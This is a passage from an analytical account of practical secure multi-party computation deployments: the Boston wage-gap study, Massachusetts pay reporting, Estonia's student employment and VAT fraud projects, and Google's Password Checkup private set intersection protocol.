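The team had two safeguards against accidental errors. The web page checked entries before masking them, which could catch a blank cell or a letter in place of a number. Employers could also resubmit before the round closed. Himmelsbach and colleagues call resubmission a guardrail for checking inputs, but it helps only if the employer notices its own mistake. No auditor compared the entries with the payrolls.

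Most employers had little reason to lie. The council did not publish individual companies' figures, and one company could barely move the average. A false entry would also have made the company's own comparison with its peers inaccurate. But an employer that hoped to advertise a good ranking had some reason to make its figures look better, and the protocol would not have detected this.

The same team ran into the problem of repairing data in a related project, the Pacesetters Initiative, through which the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce encourages large companies to buy more from local minority-owned businesses. For one week in March 2018, nine companies used a modified version of the wage software to add up four figures about their purchases. One company could not enter its number because it was above the software's limit of 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits.

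Raising the limit was difficult because other companies had already submitted shares, and shares add up correctly only under the modulus used to create them. For example, the shares 17, 58 and 67 add up to 42 modulo 100, but to 142 modulo 1,000. The team used JIFF, a more general MPC system it had also built, to convert all the existing shares to a modulus of about 1.1 trillion without opening them. In the process, the team learned that one company's figure exceeded the old limit, which anyone could have worked out from the company's public earnings reports.

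That rescue was possible because the company's entry had failed visibly. A plausible but wrong number would have gone straight into the total. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovering from incorrect submissions is often impossible because the protocol hides the information needed to find them.

### Whether the study needed MPC

The Boston study is stronger evidence than the Danish case that MPC made the cooperation possible. Employers had already promised their data, but the council had spent more than a year looking for a way to collect it, and at least one institution had turned the job down. The study went ahead once MPC removed the need for anyone to hold the payrolls.

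Nearly all the evidence comes from the council and the researchers, who had reason to be proud of the system, and none of the organisations that refused seems to have published its own account. The obstacle was legal, and lawyers have other ways to deal with liability. The city might have promised to cover the university's losses, or an insurer might have done so for a fee, but it is not clear whether anyone tried either. Borman credited the university's secure software for the employers' trust in 2023, but said in 2026 that employers trust the council because it does not "point fingers at them". Both explanations are probably true, and a newcomer with the same software but no such reputation might have struggled.

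### The Massachusetts pay law

Massachusetts later dealt with the same obstacle by compelling employers to report. The reporting rules in *An Act Relative to Salary Range Transparency*, which became law on 31 July 2024, apply to employers with at least 100 staff in the state. These employers must already file a federal form that counts their employees by sex, race and job category, and the law makes them send a copy to the state secretary. The secretary passes the copies to the state's labour office, which publishes totals for each industry. The forms themselves are not public records, and the reporting rules do not mention MPC. An employer that fails to file gets a warning the first time, a fine of up to $500 the second time and a fine of up to $1,000 the third.

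Boston University won the contract to process the data. Its 2025 article on the project describes the Boston protocol, in which companies mask their pay totals before sending them, and presents the statewide work as an extension of it. The official documents describe the statewide work quite differently.

Employers file their data with the state unmasked. The Massachusetts Secretary of State's Office, in *EEO Wage and Workforce Data Reports*, asks them to upload the form as a PDF or an image, with a file name that clearly identifies the company. Private employers also do not report pay. The federal government collected pay data with this form only for 2017 and 2018, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*. Because the state law copies the federal requirement, pay would return to the state filing only if the federal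 government asked for it again. State and local government bodies file a different form that includes salary bands, but the top band starts at $70,000 and most of their employees fall into it.

The methodology in the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) shows where MPC comes in.

| Step | Form of the data |
|---|---|
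| Employer uploads its form to the state secretary | Readable, with the employer's name |
| University and council team extracts the numbers | Readable, on computers kept offline in a locked room |
| Team computes the totals | Protected by MPC |
| Labour office publishes the totals | Totals with random noise added |

The team used text recognition software to extract the numbers and corrected the larger errors by hand before applying MPC. The noise came from differential privacy, which gave each published count of private-sector employees a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the count in the team's data.

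The report describes this as "end-to-end data confidentiality", which overstates the protection. The university never saw an employer's figures in the Boston study, but in the statewide project both the state government and the team that runs the MPC can read every form. At most, the protocol protects the numbers from someone who breaks into one of the computers during the analysis. Another Boston University article, *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, emphasises that researchers can calculate averages and counts without seeing raw payroll numbers. In the statewide project, this was true for private employers mainly because their forms contained no payroll numbers.

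Reading the forms did, however, let the team find duplicates, wrong formats and illegible pages. The team also compared the entries in each table with the row and column totals, and reviewed every discrepancy of more than 20 people. It estimated from the remaining errors that the private-sector data were about 98% accurate. In the Boston study, nobody could have made these checks on another organisation's submission.

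Mandatory reporting also brought in more employees. The 2026 report covers about 760,000 people, or 37% of the state's workforce at the private employers that file the federal form, compared with 11% of the Greater Boston workforce in the latest voluntary round. The first statewide report, Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025), covered about 816,000. These reports show which jobs women and minorities hold in private companies but not what those jobs pay, so the smaller voluntary study in Boston remains the better source on pay.

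## Estonia's study of students and taxes

By the end of 2012, 43% of the students who had enrolled in IT degrees in Estonia since 2006 had quit. Universities suspected that companies were hiring students as early as their first year, and that many of these students then preferred earning a wage to finishing their degrees. Others thought that enrolment had grown too quickly and that many new students found the subject too hard. ITL, the technology association that had earlier used MPC to compare its members' finances, commissioned a study to find out whether working kept students from graduating on time.

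A survey would have been expensive, and students ashamed of their results might not have answered honestly. The state already held the necessary data in two databases (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, *Students and Taxes*, 2016). The Ministry of Education and Research recorded when each student enrolled, graduated or quit. The Tax and Customs Board knew from social tax payments who had worked, in which months, and whether the employer was an IT company.

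Data protection law covered both databases, and tax secrecy rules also covered the tax data. Estonia's Taxation Act lists the few organisations that may receive individuals' tax records, and outside researchers were not among them. The ministry could give researchers its data if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, but the tax board would release incomes only for groups of at least three similar people.

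### Three servers and one readable list

The ministry and the tax board were the input parties. Each split its records into three additive shares on its own premises and sent one share to each computing party. The computing parties were the state's Information System Authority, the Ministry of Finance's IT centre, and Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, the MPC system used in the study. Recovering a record required all three shares. The result party was CentAR, a research centre whose statisticians typed commands into an analysis program and saw only summary figures.

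The system had semi-honest security and two protections against output leakage. The program showed a result only if it covered at least three people. According to *Smarter decisions with no privacy breaches*, a talk Bogdanov gave during the project, the computing parties also ran only the queries in the agreed study plan. The team left out differential privacy to keep the results as accurate as possible.

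One step took place without MPC. The ministry sent the tax board the students' ID codes so that the board could upload only those students' tax records. The board therefore learned which taxpayers were in the study. The parties could have made this selection under MPC, but the team considered the project difficult enough already.

### Linking records that nobody could read

To link the two databases, the servers had to find the rows that belonged to the same person. They could not do this by comparing shares, because splitting the same number again produces different shares. For example, 42 could become 17, 58 and 67 in one row and 80, 11 and 51 in another.

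The servers shuffled the rows and jointly encrypted the hidden ID codes, using a key that none of them knew. They then revealed the encrypted codes. Because the same ID always produces the same encrypted code, the servers could see which rows belonged to the same person, but not who that person was.

| Person (hidden) | Income (hidden) | Encrypted code (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| Mari | 900 | K7 |
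| Jaan | 600 | Q2 |
| Mari | 300 | K7 |

In this invented example, each server adds its shares of the two incomes marked K7 to get a share of their sum, 1,200. The method reveals how many rows each unnamed person has, though dummy rows could have hidden this.

The team used this grouping method repeatedly to turn the raw records into a usable table. The tax board's file had a row for each source of income in each month, so a student with two jobs all year had 24 rows. The ministry's file also had several rows for each student, and the servers had to determine each student's final status without reading the rows. The team gave "in progress" the code 1, "quit" 2 and "graduated" 3, then had the servers keep the highest code in each group. This worked for students who quit, came back and graduated, but it would have counted those who came back and were still studying at the end of 2012 as dropouts,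 so the team added a code 4 for them.

The servers also had to convert calendar years into years of study, since 2007 was the first year for some students and the third for others. To do this, they shifted each student's row of incomes by a hidden number of places. Every row had to be long enough for the student who had studied longest, which made the table large and mostly empty.

The real data consisted of 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records. Preparing them took about 16 days of computing.

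| Step | Running time |
|---|---|
| Combine education records | 2 h |
| Combine incomes by month | 221 h 55 min |
| Average incomes by year | 15 h 14 min |
| Join the two databases | 4 h 15 min |
| Match incomes to years of study | 141 h 11 min |
| **Total** | **384 h 35 min** |

The same steps had taken only 60 hours in a laboratory, on a larger set of invented records, because the test servers shared a local network. The real servers were in separate data centres and exchanged messages over the internet. The team believed better programming could make the two slowest steps up to ten times faster.

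Mistakes were serious because the analysts could not look at the data. At first, the software treated the sum of a number and a blank as a blank, so most students appeared to have no income. This error wasted about six days of computing. An analyst then ran the old version of the script by accident, which wasted more than eight days. Later, someone mixed up the codes for whether students had graduated or quit. The resulting charts looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study. The computing parties deleted their shares on 1 July 2015, as agreed, and some of the charts were never corrected.

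### What the records showed

Only about 20% of IT students graduated in the period studied. However, IT students worked more than other students only at master's level. About half of final-year master's students in IT had jobs at IT companies, compared with 30% of final-year bachelor's students in IT.

In *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, CentAR statisticians Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017) conclude that the bachelor's figures conflict with the universities' explanation. If IT students work no more than others, work alone can hardly explain why fewer of them graduate.

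This does not show whether a student who takes a job becomes less likely to graduate. To test that, the statisticians would have needed to compare working and non-working students on the same course, allowing for other differences between them. The linked records made this possible, and the team had built a tool for logistic regression, a standard method for such questions, but the schedule left no time to use it.

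### How the study got permission

The tax board told the team to apply to Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate. The application described the data, the organisations involved and the security measures, and came with a memo on how secret sharing and MPC work. The inspectorate also asked for a meeting. Explaining the technology to all the lawyers and technical experts involved took several months.

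In January 2014 the inspectorate replied that, although the study used individual tax records, it needed no permission because "no processing of personal data or sensitive personal data will be taking place". That reasoning could not sensibly apply to the list of student IDs, which the ministry and the tax board covered with a separate contract. The team later asked legal researchers at the University of Göttingen to examine the project. The researchers agreed that the computation on shares had not processed personal data, but declined to give general guidance. Someone would have to check each new study plan, since the same servers could be told to publish a named person's income.

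Tax secrecy required a further review. The Ministry of Finance's IT centre, which handled tax data for the tax board, asked for the full source code and installed the system to test what an analyst could learn from it. The centre approved the quality of the software but lacked the expertise to assess the cryptography, so it relied on the fact that other researchers had reviewed the protocols. The board's internal control department gave its approval only after this review, a successful test on invented data and the drafting of all the contracts.

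The IT centre's code review gave less assurance after the parties changed who compiled the software. At first, the IT centre compiled the reviewed code itself and gave the resulting programs to the Information System Authority. The parties then decided that Cybernetica would supply compiled programs to everyone for the rest of the project. From then on, all three servers ran software from one of the three computing parties, and the other two had to trust that it matched the code the IT centre had reviewed.

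### Contracts against collusion

The education ministry did not run a server, so it signed a contract with the three organisations that did. They promised to compute only the agreed functions, to delete their shares on a set date, and not to collude or uncover personal data. The tax board relied on the IT centre, which could stop the whole computation by switching off its server. The other two organisations could not restart the computation without the centre.

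Collusion would have been hard to detect, but the three organisations had little reason for it. The IT centre already had lawful access to the tax records, and researchers could obtain the education records by signing an agreement. Cybernetica would have risked its reputation as a security company for data it had no obvious use for.

### How EU law treats shares now

The inspectorate applied Estonian law based on an older EU directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in 2018. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so the legal question is whether a share counts as anonymous for the server that holds it.

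A September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice could be read as favouring MPC. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of one such bank for comments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* recounts that the SRB sent 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, marked with codes but without the key that linked the codes to people. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* explains that the court confirmed a "relative" view of personal data, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A single share might therefore seem anonymous to the server that holds it, because it looks like random noise to that server.

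The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has since drafted rules that support the opposite conclusion for a project like Estonia's. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would require an organisation that processes data on another's behalf to judge whether the data are personal from the other's perspective. The Estonian computing parties were running a study for the data owners and CentAR, and the records were certainly personal for the ministry and the tax board. Under this rule, the shares would probably be personal data on all three servers, even if no server could read them.

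The EDPB also counts people as identifiable when the means of identifying them are spread across several organisations that are reasonably likely to combine those means. A contract against collusion would help, but only as a supplement to technical protection. In the EDPB's view, a ban in a contract is not equivalent to a ban in law, because the parties can revise or ignore the contract.

If the EDPB keeps these rules, a study like Estonia's could still go ahead, but it would need a legal basis for processing personal data, and MPC would count as a security measure rather than an exemption. The law is not settled, however. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. After an October 2025 conference on MPC, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wiewiórowski, wrote in *Secure multi-party computation* that two questions were still open, namely who is legally responsible when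 nobody can see the data and whether the outputs are personal data. The EU is also revising the GDPR. The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### The same study without MPC

The Estonian project offers unusually good evidence on the counterfactual test, because CentAR also ran the study without MPC. That version used 3-anonymity, a method the tax board already accepted. The statisticians grouped students by characteristics such as degree, school and year of admission, and dropped groups of fewer than three. The tax board then supplied incomes for the remaining groups without showing which income belonged to whom.

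This rule removed 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group. Students on small courses or with unusual careers were the most likely to be removed, so the loss was not random. The statisticians also had to leave out age and sex, because including them would have made too many groups too small. They tried applying the same rule to the tax data but gave up after it removed 84% to 97% of the sample.

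The loss distorted the results. In 2009, for example, 40% of second-year IT students had jobs according to the MPC study, but 32% according to the anonymised one. Anspal and colleagues note that an error of this size would make the figure hard to use for policy. They also acknowledge that they could have lost less data by merging small groups instead of dropping them, so the comparison makes anonymisation look somewhat worse than it had to.

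On ITL's main question, though, both versions showed that IT bachelor's students worked less than other students in most years. ITL could have learned this without MPC, using a method that needed no new software and no special contract between server operators.

MPC was also not the only way to use complete records. Anspal and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of job training whose researchers had privileged access to full unemployment and tax records. CentAR had no such access, and under the tax board's rules it could analyse every student only by using MPC. The evidence therefore supports the claim that MPC let outside researchers produce accurate figures without holding the linked records, but not the broader claim that MPC made the study possible. In the anonymised study, the analyst held the merged file throughout.

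It is harder to say whether that was worth the effort. The data arrived in March 2015, more than a year after the inspectorate replied in January 2014, and European research funds supported the work. A permanent service would spread this time and money over many studies. In his thesis, *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice* (2016), Talviste proposed creating one by adding MPC to the network that Estonian state bodies already use to exchange data.

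### Records made for another purpose

The upload software checked only the data's format, so the ministry or the tax board could have entered false records without detection. But neither had a reason to, because neither stood to gain from a particular answer about working students. They had collected the records years earlier, before anyone planned the study, to run universities and collect taxes. ITL's members did have a stake in the answer, but they didn't supply the data. Its companies might have preferred to hear that their hiring did no harm, and its universities that their teaching was not to blame.

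If the study had asked IT companies how many students they employed, those worried about criticism could have given a low number. The tax records were more reliable because employers had filed them for a different purpose, under rules the tax board could enforce. But a student paid off the books would have appeared to have no job, and the computation could not have corrected that.

The statisticians could also check part of the result. Researchers were allowed to see the education records with the names removed, so CentAR knew how many students each category should have, and the totals from the MPC study matched. The statisticians could not check the incomes this way, because only the tax board and its IT centre could read them.

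## Estonia's VAT fraud system, built and not adopted

Cybernetica, whose software ran the students study, also built a prototype to catch firms that cheat on value-added tax (VAT). This time the data would have come from the firms the state suspected of lying.

A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, and pays the difference to the state. The main Estonian rate in 2014 was 20%, so a carpenter who bought wood for 1,000 euros plus 200 in VAT and sold a table for 1,500 plus 300 owed the state 100. If a firm has paid more VAT than it has charged, the state refunds the difference. Firms can cheat by hiding sales or inventing purchases.

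The Tax and Customs Board estimated that VAT fraud cost Estonia more than 220 million euros a year, according to *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2015). The board suspected about 9,700 firms. To check a firm, officials had to examine its records and those of its trading partners, and they would have needed 11 years to check one year's suspicious transactions this way.

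In 2013 the government proposed that firms attach a list of invoices to their monthly VAT return, covering every partner with whom they had done at least 1,000 euros of business that month. A computer could then compare what sellers and buyers declared. Businesses objected to the cost and to the risk of leaks. The taxpayers' association feared that some of the hundreds of officials who left the tax board every year might take with them a list of a future competitor's suppliers and customers, according to an Estonian technical report on the prototype (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2014, *Turvalist ühisarvutust kasutava käibemaksudeklaratsioonide riskianalüüsi süsteemi prototüüp*).

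Parliament passed the bill on 11 December 2013, and President Toomas Hendrik Ilves vetoed it a week later. He objected to "creating a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets". Postimees' *President refuses to proclaim the thousand euro law* reports that he also called the expected fall in fraud hypothetical and unproven. He wanted evidence that the law would defeat existing schemes and that fraudsters could not replace them with new ones. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, replied that nobody had a better idea.

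Cybernetica was designing the ordinary, unencrypted system under contract when the veto halted the work. It also had EU funding for MPC research, which it used to find out whether MPC could meet the objection about secrecy.

### Comparing both ends of a sale

Under the proposal, each firm's software would split the figures in its invoice list into three shares and send them to three hosts: the tax board, a traders' association, and the Information Systems and Registers Centre, an agency under the Ministry of Justice. The tax board would learn only which firms looked suspicious. It could then ask those firms for their invoices, or open their records with the other hosts' agreement, while all other firms' invoices stayed hidden.

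Every sale between two firms should appear in both firms' declarations, and the main check relies on this. Suppose a seller declares sales of 20,000 euros to a buyer, but the buyer declares purchases of 50,000 euros from that seller. The seller owes 4,000 euros of VAT on these sales, but the buyer deducts 10,000, so the state is 6,000 euros short. The table shows how the hosts can find the mismatch without reading either figure. Amounts are in thousands of euros, and the arithmetic is modulo 1,000.

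| | Tax board | Traders' association | Registers centre | Total modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the seller's figure | 310 | 645 | 65 | 20 |
| Shares of the buyer's figure | 120 | 730 | 200 | 50 |
| Seller's minus buyer's | 190 | 915 | 865 | 970 |

Since 970 is 30 short of 1,000, it stands for −30. The hosts never open this number. They check whether it is negative by running a comparison under MPC, as the servers in the Danish auction did. If it is negative, the tax board receives the firms' registration numbers but not the amounts. The technical report counts the mismatch as a risk for both firms, because the figures cannot show who is at fault. The seller may have hidden 30,000 euros of sales, the buyer may have invented 30,000 euros of purchases, or someone may have mistyped a figure.

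This checks whether the inputs are authentic, because the two firms have opposing incentives. The seller saves 20 cents for each euro of sales it leaves out, and the buyer earns 20 cents for each euro of purchases it declares. A buyer acting only in its own interest will therefore report the sale that the seller is trying to hide.

Two firms that coordinate their declarations can defeat the check. If both declare 20,000 euros for a sale worth 50,000, the figures match. The state loses nothing yet, because the seller saves 6,000 euros of VAT and the buyer gives up the same amount in deductions. It loses money when the buyer resells the hidden goods for cash and does not declare that sale either. The firms can also both declare 50,000 euros for goods that never existed. The buyer then deducts 10,000 euros of VAT, and the seller, a shell company, vanishes without paying it. This gap was serious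 because nearly two thirds of the firms under suspicion had no real business activity.

The comparison also fails when one partner is abroad and files no Estonian return. In *Käibemaksuseaduse muutmise seaduse põhiseaduslikkuse kontroll* (2014), a letter to the official who reviews whether laws are constitutional, the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that most VAT fraud involved cross-border trade. An unencrypted database would have had the same blind spots.

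The prototype had two further checks. One flagged a firm if the invoices it listed added up to less than 30% of the total sales on its main VAT return, which suggested that it had left some invoices out. The other marked a firm as possibly risky if one of its partners had been flagged.

### What the hosts could learn

The prototype had only semi-honest security, which the team chose for speed and for the range of calculations it allowed. The team proposed other controls to compensate. The tax board could compare totals computed under MPC with those on the main VAT return, which it could already read. The other hosts could block the board if it tried to extract individual records through a long series of queries.

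The three hosts together could have read all the data. Two of them could have learned some of it, depending on which analysis was running and how long they cooperated. The tax board and the registers centre were both state bodies, so a firm that distrusted the state would have had to trust them not to work together. The technical report had suggested the taxpayers' association and the Data Protection Inspectorate as the other two hosts, which would still have put two state bodies among the three.

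The prototype also leaked some information to the hosts. To save time, it revealed how many trading partners each flagged firm had, without naming the firm. If only one company in Estonia had that number of partners, the hosts could work out that the tax board suspected it. Bogdanov and colleagues warned that this could damage an innocent firm's reputation and that a real system must not allow it. Fixing the leak would have required substantial changes to Sharemind's database software, which the project lacked the resources to make.

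### Ten days for a month of invoices

The team tested the prototype on generated data. The largest test it completed covered 2,000 firms, with about 1.3 million lines each of sales and purchases. The numbers of invoices and partners followed the tax board's forecasts, but only ten firms in each data set had any purchases. The tests could therefore measure the system's speed, but not how much fraud it would catch.

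The first version needed more than 50 hours to add up the invoices of 2,000 firms. The second split the work among parallel processes and took less than two and a half hours. The running time still grew faster than the data, roughly tripling when the number of firms doubled from 1,000 to 2,000.

The tax board expected 80,000 firms to upload 50 million invoice lines a month. In June 2014 the team estimated that more powerful servers could do the first stage of adding up in a week, but that the later stages would take too long at that scale. In a 2015 article, it estimated that the whole job would take ten days on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The team extrapolated both times from tests on one-fortieth as many firms.

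Ten days would have met the team's own requirement to finish one month's data before the next month's arrived. But the tax board was processing VAT returns in three days, and its staff were concerned about the delay, though not much about the price of the hardware.

Speed soon became less of a problem. In the conference abstract *Sharemind*, Siim (2016), a member of the team, reported running fraud analysis on 100 million tax records in the public cloud for a few hundred dollars.

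### Rules that the analysts wanted to hide

The tax board's managers and experts accepted that MPC would protect the data better than existing technology, but its risk analysts objected to sharing their detection rules. They ran their analyses on their own, and outsiders did not know what they looked for. Under MPC, they would have had to show the rules to the other hosts and get the hosts' agreement. The rules were so sensitive that the prototype used simpler stand-ins, such as the 30% check, which Cybernetica wrote from information the board gave it.

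This conflict is hard to avoid because the hosts protect the firms by reading the program before they run it. MPC can run a program that prints every invoice just as easily as one that prints a list of suspects, and the other hosts could not tell the difference if the tax board could submit secret programs. But reading the program also shows the traders' association what triggers an investigation. A member firm that knew about the 30% rule could list invoices for 31% of its sales and pass the check. The students study avoided this conflict because nobody needed to hide the statistics from the hosts, but anyone who wanted to run secret tests on an AI model under MPC would face it too.

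Cryptography can hide a program as well as its data, but Sharemind could not do this at the time, and hiding the program would have prevented the hosts from auditing it. The tax board could have hidden only the numbers in its rules, such as the 30%, by entering them as secret inputs. That would not have satisfied the analysts, who also wanted to hide what kind of analysis they ran.

The team argued that openness would make firms more willing to accept the system. The board's Director General partly agreed, saying he wanted taxpayers to see paying tax as a social obligation and that MPC was a step in that direction. But he said sharing the rules would require significant changes to how the board analysed risk. The alternative was for MPC to become much more efficient at hiding the rules.

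### The law that passed without encryption

The political obstacle had gone by the time the technical report, dated 9 June 2014, came out. Parliament had passed an amended law on 7 May, and Ilves had approved it on 20 May. The new version gave firms more time to prepare but still let the tax board read their invoices. ERR News' *Ilves Approves Controversial Tax Bill* quotes the president as saying that the apparent conflicts with the constitution were gone, that the analysis of the law's effects had improved, and that only time would tell whether it reduced fraud.

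This timing probably mattered more than the speed or the secret rules. The tax board no longer needed MPC to get its database, and Cybernetica could go back to building the ordinary version. The counterfactual test has a clear result here, because the law required firms to take part and the state collected the invoices without MPC.

MPC would also not have addressed businesses' main complaint, the cost of compliance, because firms would still have had to prepare the same declarations. The Chamber of Commerce still thought the amended law might be unconstitutional, almost entirely because of this cost. It estimated that firms would spend about 43 million euros a year on compliance to bring in 30 million in extra tax.

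The chamber mentions business secrets only in passing in its letter, when it suggests that firms report one total for each trading partner instead of every invoice. This would have meant less work for firms and less damage from a leak, and the prototype could have run its checks on these totals. However, a leak would still have exposed each firm's suppliers and customers, which was what the taxpayers' association feared.

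### What the readable database achieved

Firms began filing the invoice lists in November 2014. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Impact of submitting the transaction information to the tax authority has proved* (2015) put the benefit at 70 million euros a year or more, instead of the 30 million the Board had first expected. In the first half of 2015, firms made about 930 fewer refund claims a month than a year earlier, which is consistent with fewer of them inventing purchases. A later planning paper for a further change to the law, *Käibemaksuseaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu väljatöötamiskavatsus*, says the gap between the VAT firms owed and what they paid fell from 254 million euros in 2013 to 128 million in 2015, and attributes the fall to the invoice lists.

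These are before-and-after comparisons by the government that introduced the system, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The VAT gap also widened again, from a low of 2% of the VAT due in 2021 to 10%, or 400 million euros, in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025). The report suggests that a shift towards services and a rise in bankruptcies contributed. About 160 million euros of the 2023 loss came from a cross-border fraud in which a firm buys goods VAT-free from another EU country, charges VAT when it resells them, and disappears without paying it to the state. Losses from this fraud showed no clear trend between 2010 and 2023, which supports the chamber's warning about cross-border trade.

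The comparison also produced many false alarms. In the first months, only 15% to 45% of trading partners' declarations matched, according to Kotta (2015), a master's thesis titled *Microsoft Dynamics AX standardlahendusel loodud käibedeklaratsiooni lisa sobivus maksupettuse automatiseeritud tuvastamisel*. Fraud alone could not explain so many mismatches. Differences in bookkeeping can also cause them, and according to the planning paper, many later turned out to be typing errors. The checks still led the tax board to assess 25 million euros of additional VAT in 2023.

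False alarms on this scale would have undermined the MPC version. Even if only half the mismatches had been of the kind the prototype flagged, it would have listed a large share of the country's firms, and the tax board would have had to ask all of them for their invoices. MPC would then have hidden far fewer firms' records than its designers intended. The analysts could have loosened the rules, but to do that well they would have needed to see what caused the mismatches.

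The tax board agreed in 2014 to consider MPC for future systems, and the team advised revisiting it in two or three years. The board does not appear to have adopted it for VAT since. Cybernetica blames the cost of buying and running hardware in the public sector and suggests using the cloud instead, in *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*.

The state has meanwhile moved towards collecting more readable data. The planning paper proposes dropping the 1,000-euro threshold, because in one year firms deducted 327 million euros of VAT that did not appear on their invoice lists. It also proposes requiring firms to send each other machine-readable invoices, to prevent typing errors. A 2024 law will let firms send the tax board raw accounting data from January 2027, and the board will calculate the tax itself.

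## Private matching of passwords, purchases and DNA orders

Like the VAT prototype, private set intersection (PSI) compares records held by different parties. It finds which items two lists have in common and hides the rest. Many people have relied on MPC without having heard of it, because Chrome and Edge use PSI to check whether a password has leaked. They compare the user's logins with a list of billions of stolen ones.

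Criminals take usernames and passwords stolen from one website and try them on others, because many people reuse passwords. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that 6.9% of leaked logins still worked because of reuse, sometimes years after the leak. Google could protect its own accounts from this without special cryptography. Thomas and Bursztein (2019), announcing the browser check, wrote that resetting reused passwords had helped protect 110 million Google users in two years.

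For accounts on other websites, the user has to ask Google whether a login has leaked. If the user sends the login itself, Google learns a working password. Google could instead publish its list of 4 billion leaked logins for users to check themselves, but criminals could then copy it. Sending a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the login, only partly helps. The server can't reverse the hash, but it could hash many likely logins and look for a match.

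### Blinding a login twice

Google released its answer in February 2019 as a Chrome extension called Password Checkup. It works in four steps.

1. Google hashes each leaked username and password together. It raises the result, *H*, to a secret power *b*, which is known as blinding. It then sorts the blinded records into 65,536 groups by the first two bytes of the original hash.
2. When the user logs in to a website, the extension hashes the login in the same way and raises it to a secret power of its own, *a*, which it picks afresh each time. It sends Google *H^a* and the first two bytes of *H*.
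3. Google raises *H^a* to the power *b* and returns the result, along with every blinded record in the matching group.
4. The extension removes its own blinding and looks for the answer among those records. If it is there, the login has leaked.

The last step works because

*((H^a)^b)^(1/a) = H^b*.

As a small example, suppose the hash is 4, the user's secret power is 3 and Google's is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The extension computes 4^3 = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. Google raises 18 to the power 5 and returns the remainder, 3. The extension then raises Google's reply to the power 4, which gives 3^4 = 81 and leaves 12. This undoes the extension's own power of 3, because 3 × 4 = 12 and the powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, so the 12th power equals the first. Google's record of the same login is 4^5 = 1,024,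 which also leaves 12, so the two match.

Google saw only 18, which any other hash could have produced with a different secret power. The user may see other records in the group, such as 8 and 2, but cannot test guesses against them without Google's help, because only Google knows its secret power. With numbers this small, anyone could try every power, so the real system uses points on an elliptic curve and a 224-bit key.

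The remaining way to attack the list is to type in other people's usernames with guessed passwords and see which pairs the service recognises. Google wanted anyone to be able to use the check without an account, so it could not limit how many queries each person made. Instead, for each query, the person asking has to run the hash function, Argon2, which needs 256 megabytes of memory and about 0.7 seconds on a good processor. A million guesses would take a single processor about eight days. The aim was to make guessing through the service no easier than guessing on the website's own login page.

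The protocol has only semi-honest security, which assumes that both parties follow its steps. A dishonest server could, for example, make the user miss a warning by blinding the user's hash with the wrong key, although Google had no obvious reason to do that.

### What the prefix reveals

The extension sends Google two unblinded bytes of the login's hash so that it doesn't have to download all the records for every check. These bytes give Google some information about the login.

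Thomas and colleagues estimate that the world's internet users have between 23 and 31 billion combinations of username and password, so between 357,000 and 476,000 combinations share each prefix. This protects a user well when the username is unknown, but much less against someone who already knows it. That person could combine the username with a million common passwords, hash each combination, and find that only about 15 match the prefix.

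The paper therefore describes a second version that takes the prefix from a hash of the username alone. That prefix reveals nothing about the password, and about 60,000 usernames share each one. Google planned to switch to this version and used a username prefix when it built the check into Chrome in December 2019. However, Google (2019) also lengthened the prefix to three bytes, which cut the number of records to compare from 4 billion to 250, and said the username would remain anonymous.

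That claim looks generous, because on the paper's estimate of 3.9 billion usernames, only about 230 would share a three-byte prefix, well below the minimum of 50,000 that the paper set for anonymity. The password stays fully blinded, though, and most people would mind exposing it more than their username.

The paper's measurements suggest that Google made this trade to reduce download time and the cost of sending data. The typical check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it spent downloading records. Sending data made up 94% of the running cost, and each extra bit of privacy nearly doubled the total cost. The three-byte prefix makes each group 256 times smaller than a two-byte prefix would.

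### The first month of warnings

Thomas and colleagues report on the extension's use between 5 February and 4 March 2019. Google does not learn from the protocol whether there was a match, so the extension sent anonymous counts separately.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| People who installed the extension | 667,716 |
| Logins checked | 21,177,237 |
| Leaked logins found | 316,531 (1.5% of logins) |
| Passwords changed | 82,761 (26% of warnings) |
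| Warnings dismissed | 81,368 (26% of warnings) |

The new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones in 94% of cases. Leaked logins were most common on entertainment sites (6.3%) and rare on financial sites (0.3%).

The 1.5% figure is probably too low for the general public. The extension counted a leaked login once but a safe one every time the person used it, and people who install a security tool may be more careful than most. It is also unclear how many of the 82,761 password changes the warnings caused, because there was no comparison group of users who had leaked passwords but received no warning. Still, a quarter is a high response to a message that asked people to find the right settings page on another company's website and think of a new password.

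### Edge and Have I Been Pwned

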